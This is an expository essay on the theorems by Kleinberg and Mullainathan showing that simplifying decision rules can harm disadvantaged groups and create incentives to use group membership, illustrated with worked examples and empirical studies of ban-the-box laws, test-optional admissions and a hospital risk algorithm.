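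Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of how fairness, interpretability and privacy interact, read the theorem as suggesting that simpler rules lose some accuracy and fairness. They also describe an experiment in which researchers varied the number of features available to a classifier and measured how equally it treated two groups. The results depended mainly on how strongly group membership, the other features and the outcome were correlated. We would expect this if a better rule always exists but ordinary training doesn't necessarily find it.

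A regulator may be able to control only which facts an institution uses, not the rule it applies. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) analyzed this case in *Algorithm Design*, using a different measure of fairness, the gap between the two groups' error rates. In their model, the institution cares only about accuracy, and the regulator can withhold or blur a fact before the institution sees it. If the institution may use group identity, completely withholding any other fact that matters to the decision leaves the regulator worse off, however they weigh accuracy against fairness. If it may not use group identity, withholding a fact such as a test score can be the best choice for some regulators. As in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem, the better alternative to dropping a fact may be to use only part of the information in it.

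### How much there is to gain

The theorem guarantees a strict gain at one admission rate but no minimum size for it. In the example, an institution with places for a quarter of the applicants gains about 0.005 in efficiency and 1.8 percentage points in equity. The gain is small because D-members with both features make up only 1% of applicants. An institution with places for half the applicants gains nothing. At that rate, the one-feature rule and the fully accurate rule both admit everyone with the first feature and no one else, so no rule could be more efficient.

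But the first improvement found may not be the largest. The middle cell of the improved rule contains A-members with one or both features, but only those D-members who have just the first feature. This makes it a graded cell, so the proof's other move applies. If the institution moves the A-members with only the first feature to the back of that cell, efficiency at a rate of 0.25 rises to about 0.90 and equity to 13.6%, compared with 0.74 and 10% under the original rule. The theorem doesn't apply to the resulting rule, because its middle cell now contains A-members with both features and D-members with only the first, so neither group's records include the other's.

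Measuring how much a real rule can be improved requires data. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024) developed a statistical test for this in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*. The analyst searches for a better rule using half of the data, then uses the other half to check that its advantage isn't due to chance. The analyst repeats this with several random splits and uses the median result, which makes it harder to get a desired answer by reporting one lucky split.

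Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to an algorithm that a hospital used to choose patients for an intensive care-management program. The data covered 48,784 patients, and the algorithm automatically enrolled the 3% with the highest risk scores. They counted a rule as more accurate if both the Black and the White patients it enrolled went on to have more chronic illnesses on average, and as fairer if the gap between the two groups' averages was smaller. They found rules that were fairer and more accurate for both groups, with a median p-value of 0.0001. They could make the algorithm much fairer without losing accuracy, but they could not show that it could be made much more accurate without losing fairness.

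This shows that a rule in actual use can be well short of the best available on both measures, but it is not evidence that simplicity was the cause. The hospital's algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, whereas the alternatives predicted illness. A linear regression also did about as well as a random forest, which combines hundreds of decision trees. In this case, the improvement came from predicting illness instead of cost, and a fairly simple rule was enough to achieve it.

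## How simplifying a rule gives a reason to use group membership

The improved rules in the first theorem use group membership to help group D. The second theorem is about how an institution that cares only about accuracy can use group membership against group D.

Start with any group-blind rule $g$ that has at least one cell mixing people of different productivity. Divide each cell into its A-members and its D-members, and score each part at its own average. If two parts have the same average, put them together again. Kleinberg and Mullainathan write $\chi(g)$ for the resulting rule. The theorem states that, under the disadvantage condition,

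$$V_{\chi(g)}(r) \ge V_g(r) \quad \text{and} \quad W_{\chi(g)}(r) \le W_g(r) \quad \text{for every } r,$$

and that both inequalities are strict at some admission rate. Adding group membership to the rule therefore raises efficiency and lowers equity.

An institution that uses the full record gains nothing by dividing its cells in this way. Everyone in a cell has the same record, so the cell's two parts have the same average and are merged again.

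### Splitting a cell by group

The proof starts with one mixed cell, $C$. Because the rule is group-blind, $C$ contains the same records for A-members as for D-members, and there must be at least two of them. Under the disadvantage condition, group A has the higher average over any such set of records. The score of the whole cell lies between the averages of its two parts:

$$\theta(C_A) > \theta(C) > \theta(C_D).$$

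Suppose first that the two parts stay where $C$ was in the queue, with the A-members in front. Let $m$ be the fraction of all applicants who are in $C$, $\sigma$ group D's share of the cell, and $t$ the fraction of all applicants the institution has admitted from the cell so far. While it is still admitting A-members from $C$, total productivity is higher than under the old rule by $t\,(\theta(C_A) - \theta(C))$, and the institution has admitted $t\sigma$ fewer D-members. Once the A-members run out, everyone still waiting in the cell belongs to group D. Total productivity is then higher by $(m-t)(\theta(C) - \theta(C_D))$, with $(m-t)(1-\sigma)$ fewer D-members admitted. Both differences last until the institution has admitted the whole cell.

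Each part then moves to the place in the queue set by its score. The A-members may overtake some cells with lower scores, and some cells with higher scores may overtake the D-members. Efficiency cannot fall, because every change puts more productive people earlier. Equity cannot rise, because the part moving forward contains only A-members and the part moving back contains only D-members. Repeating this for each mixed cell turns $g$ into $\chi(g)$.

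This proof doesn't require separating people with identical records or depend on the shape of the cells, so the theorem isn't limited to simple rules.

This result depends on the disadvantage condition. In the earlier Simpson's paradox example, where group D does better within each cell, adding group membership helps group D. When the rule uses only the first feature, its top cell has a score of 0.77, and 44% of the cell's members belong to group D. Splitting that cell by group puts the D-members first, with a score of 0.825. If there are places for 8% of applicants, efficiency rises from 0.77 to 0.825 and equity rises from 44% to 100%.

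### What the institution gains and group D loses

In the running example, the top cell of the one-feature rule has a score of 0.74. Splitting that cell by group gives the A-members a score of 0.8 and the D-members 0.2. The table shows the effect, with efficiency first and equity second.

| Admission rate | First feature only | First feature and group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.74, 10% | 0.80, 0% |
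| 0.45 | 0.74, 10% | 0.80, 0% |
| 0.48 | 0.74, 10% | 0.76, 6% |
| 0.50 | 0.74, 10% | 0.74, 10% |
| 0.75 | 0.49, 37% | 0.49, 33% |

In the top cell, 20% of the D-members have both features and are as productive as anyone. The new rule ranks these D-members below every A-member with the first feature, even though 20% of those A-members have productivity close to 0.

The gain in efficiency while the institution is admitting A-members from the cell is

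$$\theta(C_A) - \theta(C) = \sigma\,\big(\theta(C_A) - \theta(C_D)\big),$$

which here is $0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$. When group D is a small part of the cell, the institution gains little by splitting it, but the D-members can still lose every place they had.

The incentive is much larger if the institution ignores both features. Group A's average is then 0.72 and group D's is 0.02, so if it has places for half the applicants, using group membership raises efficiency from 0.37 to 0.72.

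The improved rule from the first theorem also divides the top cell, but the institution has to use the second feature to find the D-members who have both. If it discarded that feature or never collected it, it can't build the improved rule. It can still split the cell by group if it knows each person's group.

### When group membership beats a relevant fact

An institution may also have to choose which facts to collect. In one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, an institution that can collect only one variable does best by choosing group membership, even though group membership has no effect on productivity and the other variables do.

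In this example, an applicant with at least two of three features has a productivity of 1, and everyone else has a productivity of 0. Half of the applicants belong to each group. An A-member has each feature independently with probability $1 - \varepsilon$, and a D-member with probability $\varepsilon$.

Take $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and suppose that there are places for half the applicants. If the institution looks only at group, it admits all the A-members, whose average productivity is

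$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.972.$$

If it looks at one feature instead, it admits everyone who has that feature, and 90% of them are A-members. Each of these people needs at least one of the other two features. An A-member has a 99% chance of this, and a D-member 19%, so the average is

$$0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.19 = 0.910.$$

(The paper's printed formulas for these averages are twice too large, because they leave out the fact that each group is only half of the applicants. This doesn't affect the comparison.)

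Selecting by group is more accurate than selecting by one feature because group membership gives some information about all three features, whereas checking one feature establishes only whether someone has that one. An A-member who lacks the chosen feature still has an 81% chance of having the other two, which is far higher than the chance for a D-member who has it. But the more accurate rule is worse for group D, which gets 10% of the places if the institution selects by a feature and none if it selects by group.

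Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove the result for sufficiently small $\varepsilon$. The difference between the two averages is $\varepsilon(1 - 4\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon^2)$, so group membership is the better choice when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.29. The groups must therefore be very different, though not quite as different as in the numbers above.

If the institution can use only two variables, the best choice depends on the number of places. When it can admit 41% of applicants, two features give an average of 1, compared with 0.99 for one feature and group. When it can admit half, one feature and group give 0.972, compared with 0.91 for two features. With three variables, the institution can use all three features and ignore group.

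The example shows that group membership can replace a relevant fact, rather than just being added to the facts already in use. It proves only that a preference for group membership over a relevant fact can arise. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open how often it would.

### Facts unseen and facts discarded

Economists had already described a similar incentive in work on statistical discrimination, which means using group membership as a stand-in for relevant facts that the decision-maker does not see. Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed the idea in the early 1970s.

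Phelps considered an employer who has one noisy measure of an applicant's skill, such as a test score. The employer's best estimate is a weighted average of the score $y$ and the average skill $\mu$ of the people the applicant is drawn from:

$$\hat{q} = w\,y + (1 - w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{1/\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{1/\sigma^2 + 1/\sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of skill and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the error in the score. The noisier the score, the more the estimate depends on the group average. Suppose $w$ is one half and two applicants score 120, one from a group with an average of 100 and the other from a group with an average of 90. The employer estimates their skill at 110 and 105. If the score measured skill perfectly, the employer would not need the averages.

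The second theorem has much the same logic, because the average productivity of the people in a cell is the same whether the institution discarded a fact about them or never had it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see their contribution as showing that simplification in general, and not only missing variables, can create the link with discrimination, including in a decision tree that looks up different facts about different people. They also point out that their first theorem applies even to rules that ignore group membership, so the harm it describes doesn't depend on using group as a stand-in for something else.

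I would add one practical difference, which concerns the remedy. An employer who cannot see a fact may have no way of learning it, but a college that has stopped reading essays can start again.
 
### Hiding criminal records from employers

An institution has the same incentive to use group membership whether it can't see a fact or discards it, so studies of withheld information are relevant to the second theorem. They can't test the theorem, which is about what an institution seeking accuracy would gain, but they can show whether real institutions respond as we would expect from the theorem. Institutions don't always respond this way, and one important reason is that the law often forbids it.

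Much of the evidence comes from "ban the box" laws in the United States, which remove the question about criminal records from job applications and make employers wait until later in the hiring process to ask. The laws are meant to help people with records get work. But because Black men are more likely than White men to have a record, hiding this information could lead employers to use an applicant's race to guess whether he has one.

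Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested this with about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men. They sent the applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the laws took effect, randomly assigning each applicant's criminal history and race, which his name signaled. Among employers who asked about records, White applicants got slightly more callbacks than otherwise identical Black applicants. That gap more than quadrupled once the laws took effect, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research's *Starr and Agan find that 'ban the box' laws may increase employment discrimination*. White applicants then got 43% more callbacks. According to the economics site EconoFact, Black men with records gained a little from the change, but those without records lost more.

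Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite this experiment as a real-world analogue of their results, and it fits the second theorem well. Employers lost a fact they had been using, and race came to matter more. A constant prejudice against Black applicants could explain the gap before the laws, but it would not easily explain such a large increase. However, the employers may not have been predicting accurately. In the theorem, a rule scores each group at its true average, but real employers may overestimate how many Black applicants have records. The gap in callbacks could then grow without any gain in accuracy.

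The experiment measured callbacks, while Doleac and Hansen (2020) studied employment in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, using differences in when states and cities adopted the laws. They estimated that the laws reduced the probability of having a job by 3.4 percentage points (5.1%) for young Black men without a college degree. An earlier version, *Does "Ban the Box" Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, also reported a fall of 2.3 points (2.9%) for young, low-skilled Hispanic men.

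Later work casts doubt on these estimates. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, found that the original analysis had miscoded some of the laws. After they corrected the errors, the results were still similar in one national survey, the Current Population Survey, but the effect was no longer statistically significant in another, the American Community Survey. The American Community Survey is much larger and better able to detect an effect of that size, so lack of data is not a good explanation for the second result. They also found no evidence that sample composition or survey weights accounted for the difference.

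Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, found no systematic link between the laws and the employment of less-educated men of any racial or ethnic group. Their data ran from 2004 to 2019, by which time the laws were more widespread and covered more private employers. They suggest that the laws are hard to enforce and that many employers were already willing to hire people with records. The one exception they report is that laws covering all state and local public-sector employees reduced employment by 4% among less-educated Hispanic men aged 25 to 34. A national study of public-sector hiring, described in the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective*, also found no evidence of harm to young minority men with little education.

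These findings can all be true. An employer may use race when choosing whom to call back, but the effect on total employment may be too small to measure because rejected applicants can find work elsewhere and many employers are not affected. I think there is fairly good evidence that hiding records changes employers' behavior, but only weak evidence that it reduces young Black men's overall employment.

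Research on other kinds of information is consistent with the callback experiment. EconoFact describes a study in which bans on checking applicants' credit histories reduced job-finding rates among Black job-seekers by 7 to 16%. In another, allowing employers to test for drugs raised the employment of low-skilled Black men by 7 to 30%. The second result is useful because it shows the effect of giving employers information rather than taking it away.

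This doesn't settle what the law should be. A writer at the labor law blog OnLabor argues that even if employers respond to these laws by discriminating, letting them exclude people with records is the wrong way to prevent that discrimination.

### A model of dropping the test

College admissions offer a second source of evidence. Many American colleges stopped requiring SAT or ACT scores during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Garg, Li and Monachou (2020) extended Phelps's model to study that decision in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*. In their model, a college sees several noisy measures of each applicant's skill, such as grades, recommendation letters and a test score, and knows the applicant's group.

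Skill has the same distribution in both groups, so neither is disadvantaged in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's sense. The groups differ in how well the college can read their applications. It may know the grading standards and the teachers at one applicant's school but have never heard of another's. Write $P_g$ for the total precision of the measures for group $g$, which is the sum of one over each measure's error variance. The college's estimates of skill in that group have a variance of

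$$\sigma^2 \, \frac{P_g}{1/\sigma^2 + P_g}.$$

When the college has little information about applicants, it estimates that nearly all of them are close to average. A selective college admits only people with high estimates, so it admits fewer people from the group it knows less about.

In a made-up example of such a college, skill has a standard deviation of 1, half of the applicants belong to each group, and the college has places for 10% of all applicants. The test has a precision of 2 for both groups, and everything else the college knows about applicants has a precision of 3 for group A and 1 for group D. Dropping the test lowers group D's share of the places from 47% to 39%, and the average skill of those admitted from 1.56 to 1.39 standard deviations above the mean. Both accuracy and fairness fall because the test was the college's best source of information about group D.

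This assumes that everyone can take the test. Garg and colleagues also consider applicants who cannot, and so cannot apply to a college that requires it. They prove that dropping the test then increases group D's share if the proportion of that group with access to the test is below a threshold. With the numbers above, and full access for group A, the threshold is about 70%. Access that low is plausible, since they cite a finding that for every ten poor students who get a college-ready score, another five would get one if tested but take neither exam.

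In the model, then, neither policy is always better. In simulations based on application data from the University of Texas at Austin, Garg and colleagues found realistic cases in which dropping the test improved every measure and others in which it worsened every measure. The results also depend on what other colleges do. If a top college requires the test and a less popular one doesn't, some middling applicants may skip the test and settle for the less popular college.

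One of their results contrasts with the second theorem. In a simulation with testing barriers, a college that considered group membership came closer than one that ignored it to giving equally skilled applicants from the two groups the same chance of admission, at every level of skill. The same grade or letter can mean different things in different groups, and a college that knows an applicant's group can correct for that. Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume that a feature means the same thing for everybody, so their model needs no such correction, and they measure fairness by group D's share of places rather than by individual chances of admission.

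### Test scores at Dartmouth

Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025), in *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*, studied applicants to Dartmouth College, which is highly selective. Dartmouth required test scores from people who applied in 2017 and 2018 and made them optional in 2021 and 2022. In the later period, 46% of applicants asked the college not to consider their scores. About a fifth of these applicants had already sent in a score, so the researchers could see scores that the admissions officers had not seen.

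They could then compare people with similar scores who did and didn't report them. They counted an applicant as less advantaged if they would be in the first generation of their family to go to college, came from one of the most challenged fifth of American high schools, or lived in a neighborhood with below-median income. The table gives admission rates for applicants who scored at least 1420 out of 1600 on the SAT. The second row comes from the same regressions as the first.

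| Applicants scoring 1420 or more | Score withheld | Score reported |
|---|---|---|
| Less advantaged | 2.9% | 10.2% |
| More advantaged | 4.6% | 8.2% |

The less advantaged applicants did worse than the more advantaged ones when the college couldn't see the scores, and better when it could. This closely matches the first harm in the essay example, where strong writers from group D lose their chance to show what they can do. Applicants from high schools that rarely send anyone to Dartmouth also gained more from reporting a high score, which suggests the college had trouble judging them without one.

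Applicants in this comparison chose whether to report their scores, so those who withheld a high score may have had weaker applications in other ways. The gap persisted when Sacerdote and colleagues controlled for other information used in admissions. Among less advantaged applicants, high scorers gained 9.8 percentage points more from reporting than low scorers did. Among more advantaged applicants, the difference was 3.6 points. The researchers also had to assume that the withheld scores they could see were typical of those they couldn't.

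The study is less helpful on the second theorem, because Dartmouth does not use an applicant's background the way a college that only wanted accurate predictions would. Among enrolled students with an SAT score of 1500, the less advantaged earned first-year grades about 0.1 points lower on a four-point scale. A college that knew only the score, and wanted only high first-year grades, would have a reason to rank less advantaged applicants below others with the same score. Dartmouth does the opposite. When it required scores, it admitted 8.0% of less advantaged applicants who scored between 1400 and 1440, compared with 3.8% of the others. It treats a score of 1400 as more impressive from a school where few students reach 1200. This resembles the improved rules of the first theorem, which combine a fact with group membership to find strong D-members.

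Less advantaged students as a whole also did not lose places under the optional policy. Their share of enrolled students rose from 16% to 18% after the change, even though their share of applicants fell from 24% to 20%. Sacerdote and colleagues suggest that less advantaged applicants with lower scores took some of the places that high scorers missed by not reporting. *Test-Optional College Admissions*, which used data from the largest college application platform in the United States, also found that elite colleges in general enrolled more students with high grades and lower scores, especially first-generation and lower-income students, although underrepresented students did not apply at higher rates.

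By Kleinberg and Mullainathan's measure, then, giving up some information may have made these colleges slightly fairer. This is consistent with the first theorem, which doesn't guarantee that the fully informed rule would admit more D-members than a simple one. Giving up the information probably also reduced accuracy somewhat. Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025) found in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* that test scores predict first-year grades at several elite colleges about four times as strongly as high school grades do.

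A test-optional policy is also an imperfect example of simplification, because the college still sees some scores and can draw conclusions from a missing one. *Strategic Disclosure of Test Scores* (2023) found that applicants to 50 major colleges tended to report high scores and withhold low ones, and that they also considered how selective a college was and what it said about testing. A less advantaged applicant who withholds a 1450 because it is below the college's usual range may therefore look like someone with a much lower score. That harm comes from the applicant's mistake in withholding the score, and it would not arise at a college that looked at no scores at all.

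## What the results assume and where they stop

The theorems describe an invented population of applicants and an institution that knows everything about it. Real applicants and institutions differ from this in several ways, some of which make a theorem's conclusion fail and some of which matter little.

### When a lower average is not enough

The Simpson's paradox example from Kleinberg and Mullainathan shows that a lower average for group D is not enough for either theorem to apply. In the full population below, the ratio in the last column does not rise steadily with productivity, so the disadvantage condition fails.

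| First feature | Second feature | Productivity | Share of all applicants: group A | Share of all applicants: group D | Ratio of A to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| Yes | No | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 3.00 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| No | No | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.97 |

Group D does better both among people with the first feature and among people without it. Group A still does better overall because 20% of its members have the first feature, which matters most, compared with 16% of group D. The overall averages for group A and then group D are

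$$0.20 \times 0.72 + 0.80 \times 0.047 = 0.1816, \qquad 0.16 \times 0.825 + 0.84 \times 0.05 = 0.174.$$

Once we know whether someone has the first feature, only the second is unknown, and D-members are more likely to have it. Among people with the first feature, 75% of D-members also have the second, compared with 40% of A-members.

The simple rule that uses the first feature and the group ranks D-members with the feature first, then A-members with it, then D-members without it, then the remaining A-members. By the time it has filled 18% of the places, it has admitted everyone with the first feature, who are the most productive 18% of applicants. Any rule that is equally efficient at that point must have admitted the same people, and the simple rule already ranks the D-members among them first. After that, it admits only D-members until none are left. Equity therefore cannot rise at any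 admission rate unless efficiency falls at some rate, so no rule can strictly improve on this one. The second theorem fails too, because, as explained earlier, adding group membership to the first feature helps group D.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that group D makes up 60% of the most productive applicants here, so it is debatable whether the example captures what people mean by disadvantage. They leave open how far the condition could be weakened.

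In the general version of the model, which allows any finite list of records and any graded rule, the condition can't be weakened at all. If it fails, there are two records, next to each other in order of productivity, where the better record has the lower ratio of A-members to D-members. Group D then has the higher average over those two records. Suppose a rule lumps the two records together, separately for each group, and gives every other row its own cell. Its efficiency is already as high as possible except when it is choosing among people with these two records, and then D-members go first. So no rule can strictly improve on it. If the rule instead lumps the two records together without regard to group, adding group membership helps group D, contrary to the second theorem.

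This argument is inconclusive for simple rules, because the two records may differ in several features, and then no simple cell contains only those two.

The full condition is very demanding. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible records, and the ratio has to move in the right direction at all 1,023 steps between them. But an institution asking about one particular rule can rely on weaker assumptions. The first theorem holds for group-blind rules without the condition. The second holds for a given group-blind rule if group A has the higher average in each of the rule's mixed cells. The institution may be able to check this from past results.

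### Records that mean the same thing in both groups

The model also assumes that two people with the same features are equally productive, whatever their groups. Liang and colleagues describe two ways this assumption can fail in practice. High-income students may score higher than equally able students from poorer families because they have better access to test preparation. A feature can also be more informative about one group than another. Liang and colleagues cite findings that SAT scores predict college grades better for high-income students, and that past health care costs predict medical needs better for White patients than for Black patients.

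A modest bias of the first kind can reverse the second theorem's conclusion. In the essay example, group A's average productivity was 92 and group D's was 86. Suppose coaching has improved group A's essays, so that a D-member is seven points more productive than an A-member with an equally good essay. Group D's average is then 93, and a college that reads no essays has a reason to favor group D. Simplifying the rule did not create the incentive to consider group, because a college that reads every essay has it too. A strong writer from group D now has a productivity of 107, compared with 100 for one from group A.

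Biased outcome measurements can work against group D instead. If supervisors underrate D-members and a company relies on those ratings, D-members will appear to do worse than A-members with identical records. The company then has a reason to use group membership against D-members, even if it already uses every recorded fact.

The first theorem holds up better when group affects productivity, at least for group-blind rules. If the members of at least one group in a cell differ in productivity, the institution can form a small new cell from the more productive members of each group, with a slightly larger share of D-members than the old cell had. If the increase is small enough, the new cell still has a higher average than the old one. The institution can then add a cross-section of the old cell to the new one until the new cell ranks just ahead of the old cell and passes no other cell. Both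 efficiency and equity then rise.

Estimates by Liang and colleagues offer a rough check on whether real records mean the same thing in both groups. If they do, the algorithm that makes the fewest mistakes about one group also makes the fewest about the other. The researchers trained one algorithm on Black patients and another on White patients from the hospital data described earlier, then tested both on each group. The error rate for Black patients was 4.2% with the algorithm trained on Black patients and 4.9% with the one trained on White patients. For White patients, the rates were 1.9% and 1.8%. This suggests that the same record meant somewhat different things for the two groups, although the algorithm trained on White patients may have seen too few patients like the Black patients in the test. In a second dataset, on whether people with diabetes would return to the hospital, the groups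 were men and women. All four error rates were about 39%, as expected if records mean the same thing for both groups.

The results also assume that every record occurs in both groups. Detailed records can violate this assumption. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that a person's consumption patterns reveal their gender almost perfectly. For rules that separate the groups, the proof of the first theorem begins with an A-member and a D-member who have the same record but different scores. If no such pair exists, the theorem can fail. Suppose every A-member has a productivity of 90 or 80, and every D-member 20 or 10. A rule based only on group ranks all the A-members first. It gives the same score to people of different productivity, yet no rule can admit more D-members at any stage without losing efficiency.

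### Learning productivity from data

The model assumes that each cell's score is its true average productivity, but a real institution has to estimate that average from past applicants. Agarwal's (2020) master's thesis, *Trade-Offs between Fairness, Interpretability, and Privacy in Machine Learning*, builds on the model and explicitly makes the same assumption to keep sampling error out of the analysis.

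Sampling error can be a good reason to prefer a simple rule. With ten binary features and two groups there are 2,048 rows, so an institution with results for 10,000 past applicants has about five per row. If a simple rule sorts those applicants into only a few cells, each cell has thousands of people and the institution can estimate its average well. The simple rule may therefore rank new applicants more accurately than a rule that scores every row separately.

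Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that methods for building decision trees usually stop splitting when the groups become too small, which gives up some real information to avoid fitting noise. They treat this as another reason for simplifying, and one that harms equity in the same way. That is correct if the simplified rule is compared with the best possible rule, but an institution with limited data doesn't know which rule that is.

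The improved rule may need only one extra cell, which is much easier to estimate than the full table. But that cell often contains D-members with the best records, who tend to be rare. Suppose that 74% of the people in a cell succeed, that the true success rate of the D-members who deserve promotion is 85%, and that the institution has results for ten of them. There is an 18% chance that seven or fewer succeeded, which would make them look worse than the cell as a whole. The institution could get a better estimate by including A-members with the same record, but only if people with that record succeed at the same rate in both groups.

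### Scores that are not averages

The first theorem assumes that each cell is assigned its true average, so it does not cover an institution that uses a simple rule and then deliberately favors group D. In the running example, when there are places for a quarter of the applicants, the rule that uses only the first feature has an efficiency of 0.74 and an equity of 10%. If the institution still puts everyone with the first feature ahead of everyone without it, but admits D-members first within each set, efficiency falls to 0.68 and equity rises to 20%.

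No rule can strictly improve on this policy. Once it has filled half the places, it has admitted the most productive half of the applicants, with the D-members ranked first. It gives up some accuracy for some fairness, the compromise that many people expected from simple rules in general. The theorem does not apply because the policy ranks D-members with the first feature, who average 0.2, ahead of A-members who average 0.8.

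Linear scores, such as the points systems mentioned earlier, also fall outside the theorem. They have the form

$$L(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_k x_k.$$

Suppose the institution in the running example gives two points for the first feature and one for the second. The four possible records score 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the system does not group people with different records together. Its scores also don't match the true averages. If we rescale them to run from 0 to 1, someone with only the first feature gets 0.67, although their productivity is almost 0. But the ranking is perfect, so no rule can strictly improve on it. The theorem therefore can't extend to every linear score.

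In a points system where each feature is worth one point, everyone with exactly one feature gets the same score. A simple rule cannot have "exactly one feature" as a cell, but the general version of the theorem allows it. Replacing each point total with the true average for the people who have it gives a group-blind rule with a mixed cell, and another rule can strictly improve on it.

That leaves points systems that rank some records in the wrong order. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to linear scores, and one difficulty they mention is that linear scores need not be true averages. We can answer the question for group-blind scores if we allow the improved rule to be any ranking, whether or not its scores are true averages. If a group-blind score puts record $x'$ ahead of the more productive record $x$, we can swap a few A-members who have $x'$ with an equal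 number of D-members who have $x$. Efficiency and equity both rise at admission rates between the two positions, and neither falls at any other rate. So a group-blind points system can be improved in this way unless it ranks every record correctly.

### Agarwal's version

The 2021 version of this work, in which Agarwal measures fairness by counting mistakes, needs the disadvantage condition for only one of its four theorems. Each applicant is either good or bad, and a cell's score is the chance that someone in it is good. Accuracy is the proportion of good applicants among those admitted. Unfairness is a weighted count of four kinds of mistake:

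$$U = \alpha\,FN_D + \beta\,FP_A + \gamma\,FN_A + \delta\,FP_D, \qquad \gamma \le \alpha, \quad \delta \le \beta.$$

$FN$ (false negatives) stands for good applicants whom the rule rejects and $FP$ (false positives) for bad applicants whom it accepts, in the group shown. Under the inequalities, mistakes that hurt group D count at least as much as those that hurt group A. Agarwal's thesis had counted only the first two kinds of mistake.

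Each theorem says that for every rule of a certain type that mixes people with different chances of success, a better rule exists.

| Theorem | Type of rule | Strictly better on | Disadvantage condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Group-blind | Accuracy and fairness | Not needed |
| 2 | Group-blind | Accuracy, fairness and equity | Not needed |
| 3 | Graded | Accuracy and fairness, with equity no lower | Not needed |
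| 4 | Graded | Accuracy, fairness and equity | Needed |

All four still assume that people with the same features have the same chance of success in both groups, that every record occurs in both groups, and that there are no coincidental ties. They also assume that the true chances are known.

If productivity is treated as the chance of being good, the third theorem applies to the Simpson's paradox example, where Kleinberg and Mullainathan found that no strict improvement was possible. The rule's top cell contains D-members with the first feature, whose average score is 0.825. The institution can move those who also have the second feature, and score 0.9, to the front. It then admits more good D-members and fewer bad ones, so fairness rises by Agarwal's measure, although the number of D-members admitted stays the same at every admission rate.

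Agarwal's measure closely follows accuracy. If all four weights are equal, the two are equivalent, as he notes, and his first theorem then establishes only that a more accurate rule exists. The change of measure also affects how the fully accurate rule compares in fairness with a simple one. In the running example with places for 37% of applicants, the one-feature rule is wrong about 19% of applicants and the fully accurate rule is wrong about none. By Agarwal's measure, the fully accurate rule is fairer unless all the weights are zero, even though it reduces group D's share of the places from 10% to 3%.

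Whether his proof works depends on how we read "fraction" in his definitions of the four mistakes. In the proof, he moves a few promising D-members up the ranking. He says this increases accepted bad D-members by no more than it reduces accepted bad A-members, and increases rejected good A-members by no more than it reduces rejected good D-members. Both claims are true if each mistake is a fraction of all applicants, because the promoted D-members include more good people than the group they displace. The rest of the proof then follows from the inequalities between the weights.

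It can be false if mistakes are measured as rates within each group, which is how researchers often define false positives. Suppose group D is a tenth of the applicants, and in each group half the members have a 60% chance of being good and the other half a 40% chance. The institution has places for 1% of applicants. A lottery accepts 1% of the bad applicants in each group. If the institution instead gives all the places to the more promising D-members, as in the proof, it accepts none of the bad A-members but 8% of the bad D-members. If unfairness counts only false positives, with equal weight for both groups, it rises fourfold.

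The theorem might still be true with rates. In this example, promoting the more promising members of both groups in equal proportion lowers both rates to 0.8%. But the published proof does not establish the theorem for rates. It is better to read the quantities as fractions of all applicants, because his measure matches accuracy at equal weights only under that reading.

Agarwal omits the proof of the fourth theorem, saying that essentially the same construction as in the original paper works. That construction does work if we again count mistakes as fractions of all applicants. Each step either moves D-members ahead of people who are no more likely to be good, or moves A-members behind people who are no less likely to be good, so no step makes the weighted count worse.

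### The gap between error rates

Later theory has mostly changed the measure of fairness or the institution's choices and does not overturn either theorem. The most developed example is Liang and colleagues' work on regulators who withhold facts, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in May 2026. They call an algorithm more accurate if it makes fewer mistakes about both groups, and fairer if the gap between the groups' error rates is smaller. Their "fairness-accuracy frontier" is the set of outcomes that no algorithm can improve in both respects. This standard resembles strict improvement, but neither is a special case of the other.

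The shape of the fairness-accuracy frontier depends on what Liang and colleagues call group skew. The available facts are skewed toward a group if that group has the lower error rate even under the algorithm that is best for the other group. Liang and colleagues show that making more mistakes about both groups to narrow the gap between their error rates can be justified only when there is skew.

In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model, if group membership is irrelevant once the features are known, the same algorithm is best for both groups. Unless its error rates for the two groups happen to be equal, the only way to narrow the gap between them is to make more mistakes about everyone. A person who cares mainly about that gap could therefore prefer a less accurate rule to the fully accurate one, and discarding information is one way to produce such a rule.

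Even so, discarding a fact entirely may not be the best way to narrow the gap. In an example by Liang and colleagues, half the members of each group are qualified. A test identifies them perfectly in one group but is right only 60% of the time in the other. Without the test, an institution can only guess, and it gets half of each group wrong. With the test, the error rates are 0% and 40%. A regulator that cares only about the gap would ban the test if it had to treat both groups alike. If it can take group into account, it can instead make the first group's results less accurate until both error rates are 40%. Both groups then do better than under a ban, although the institution makes avoidable mistakes about the first group.

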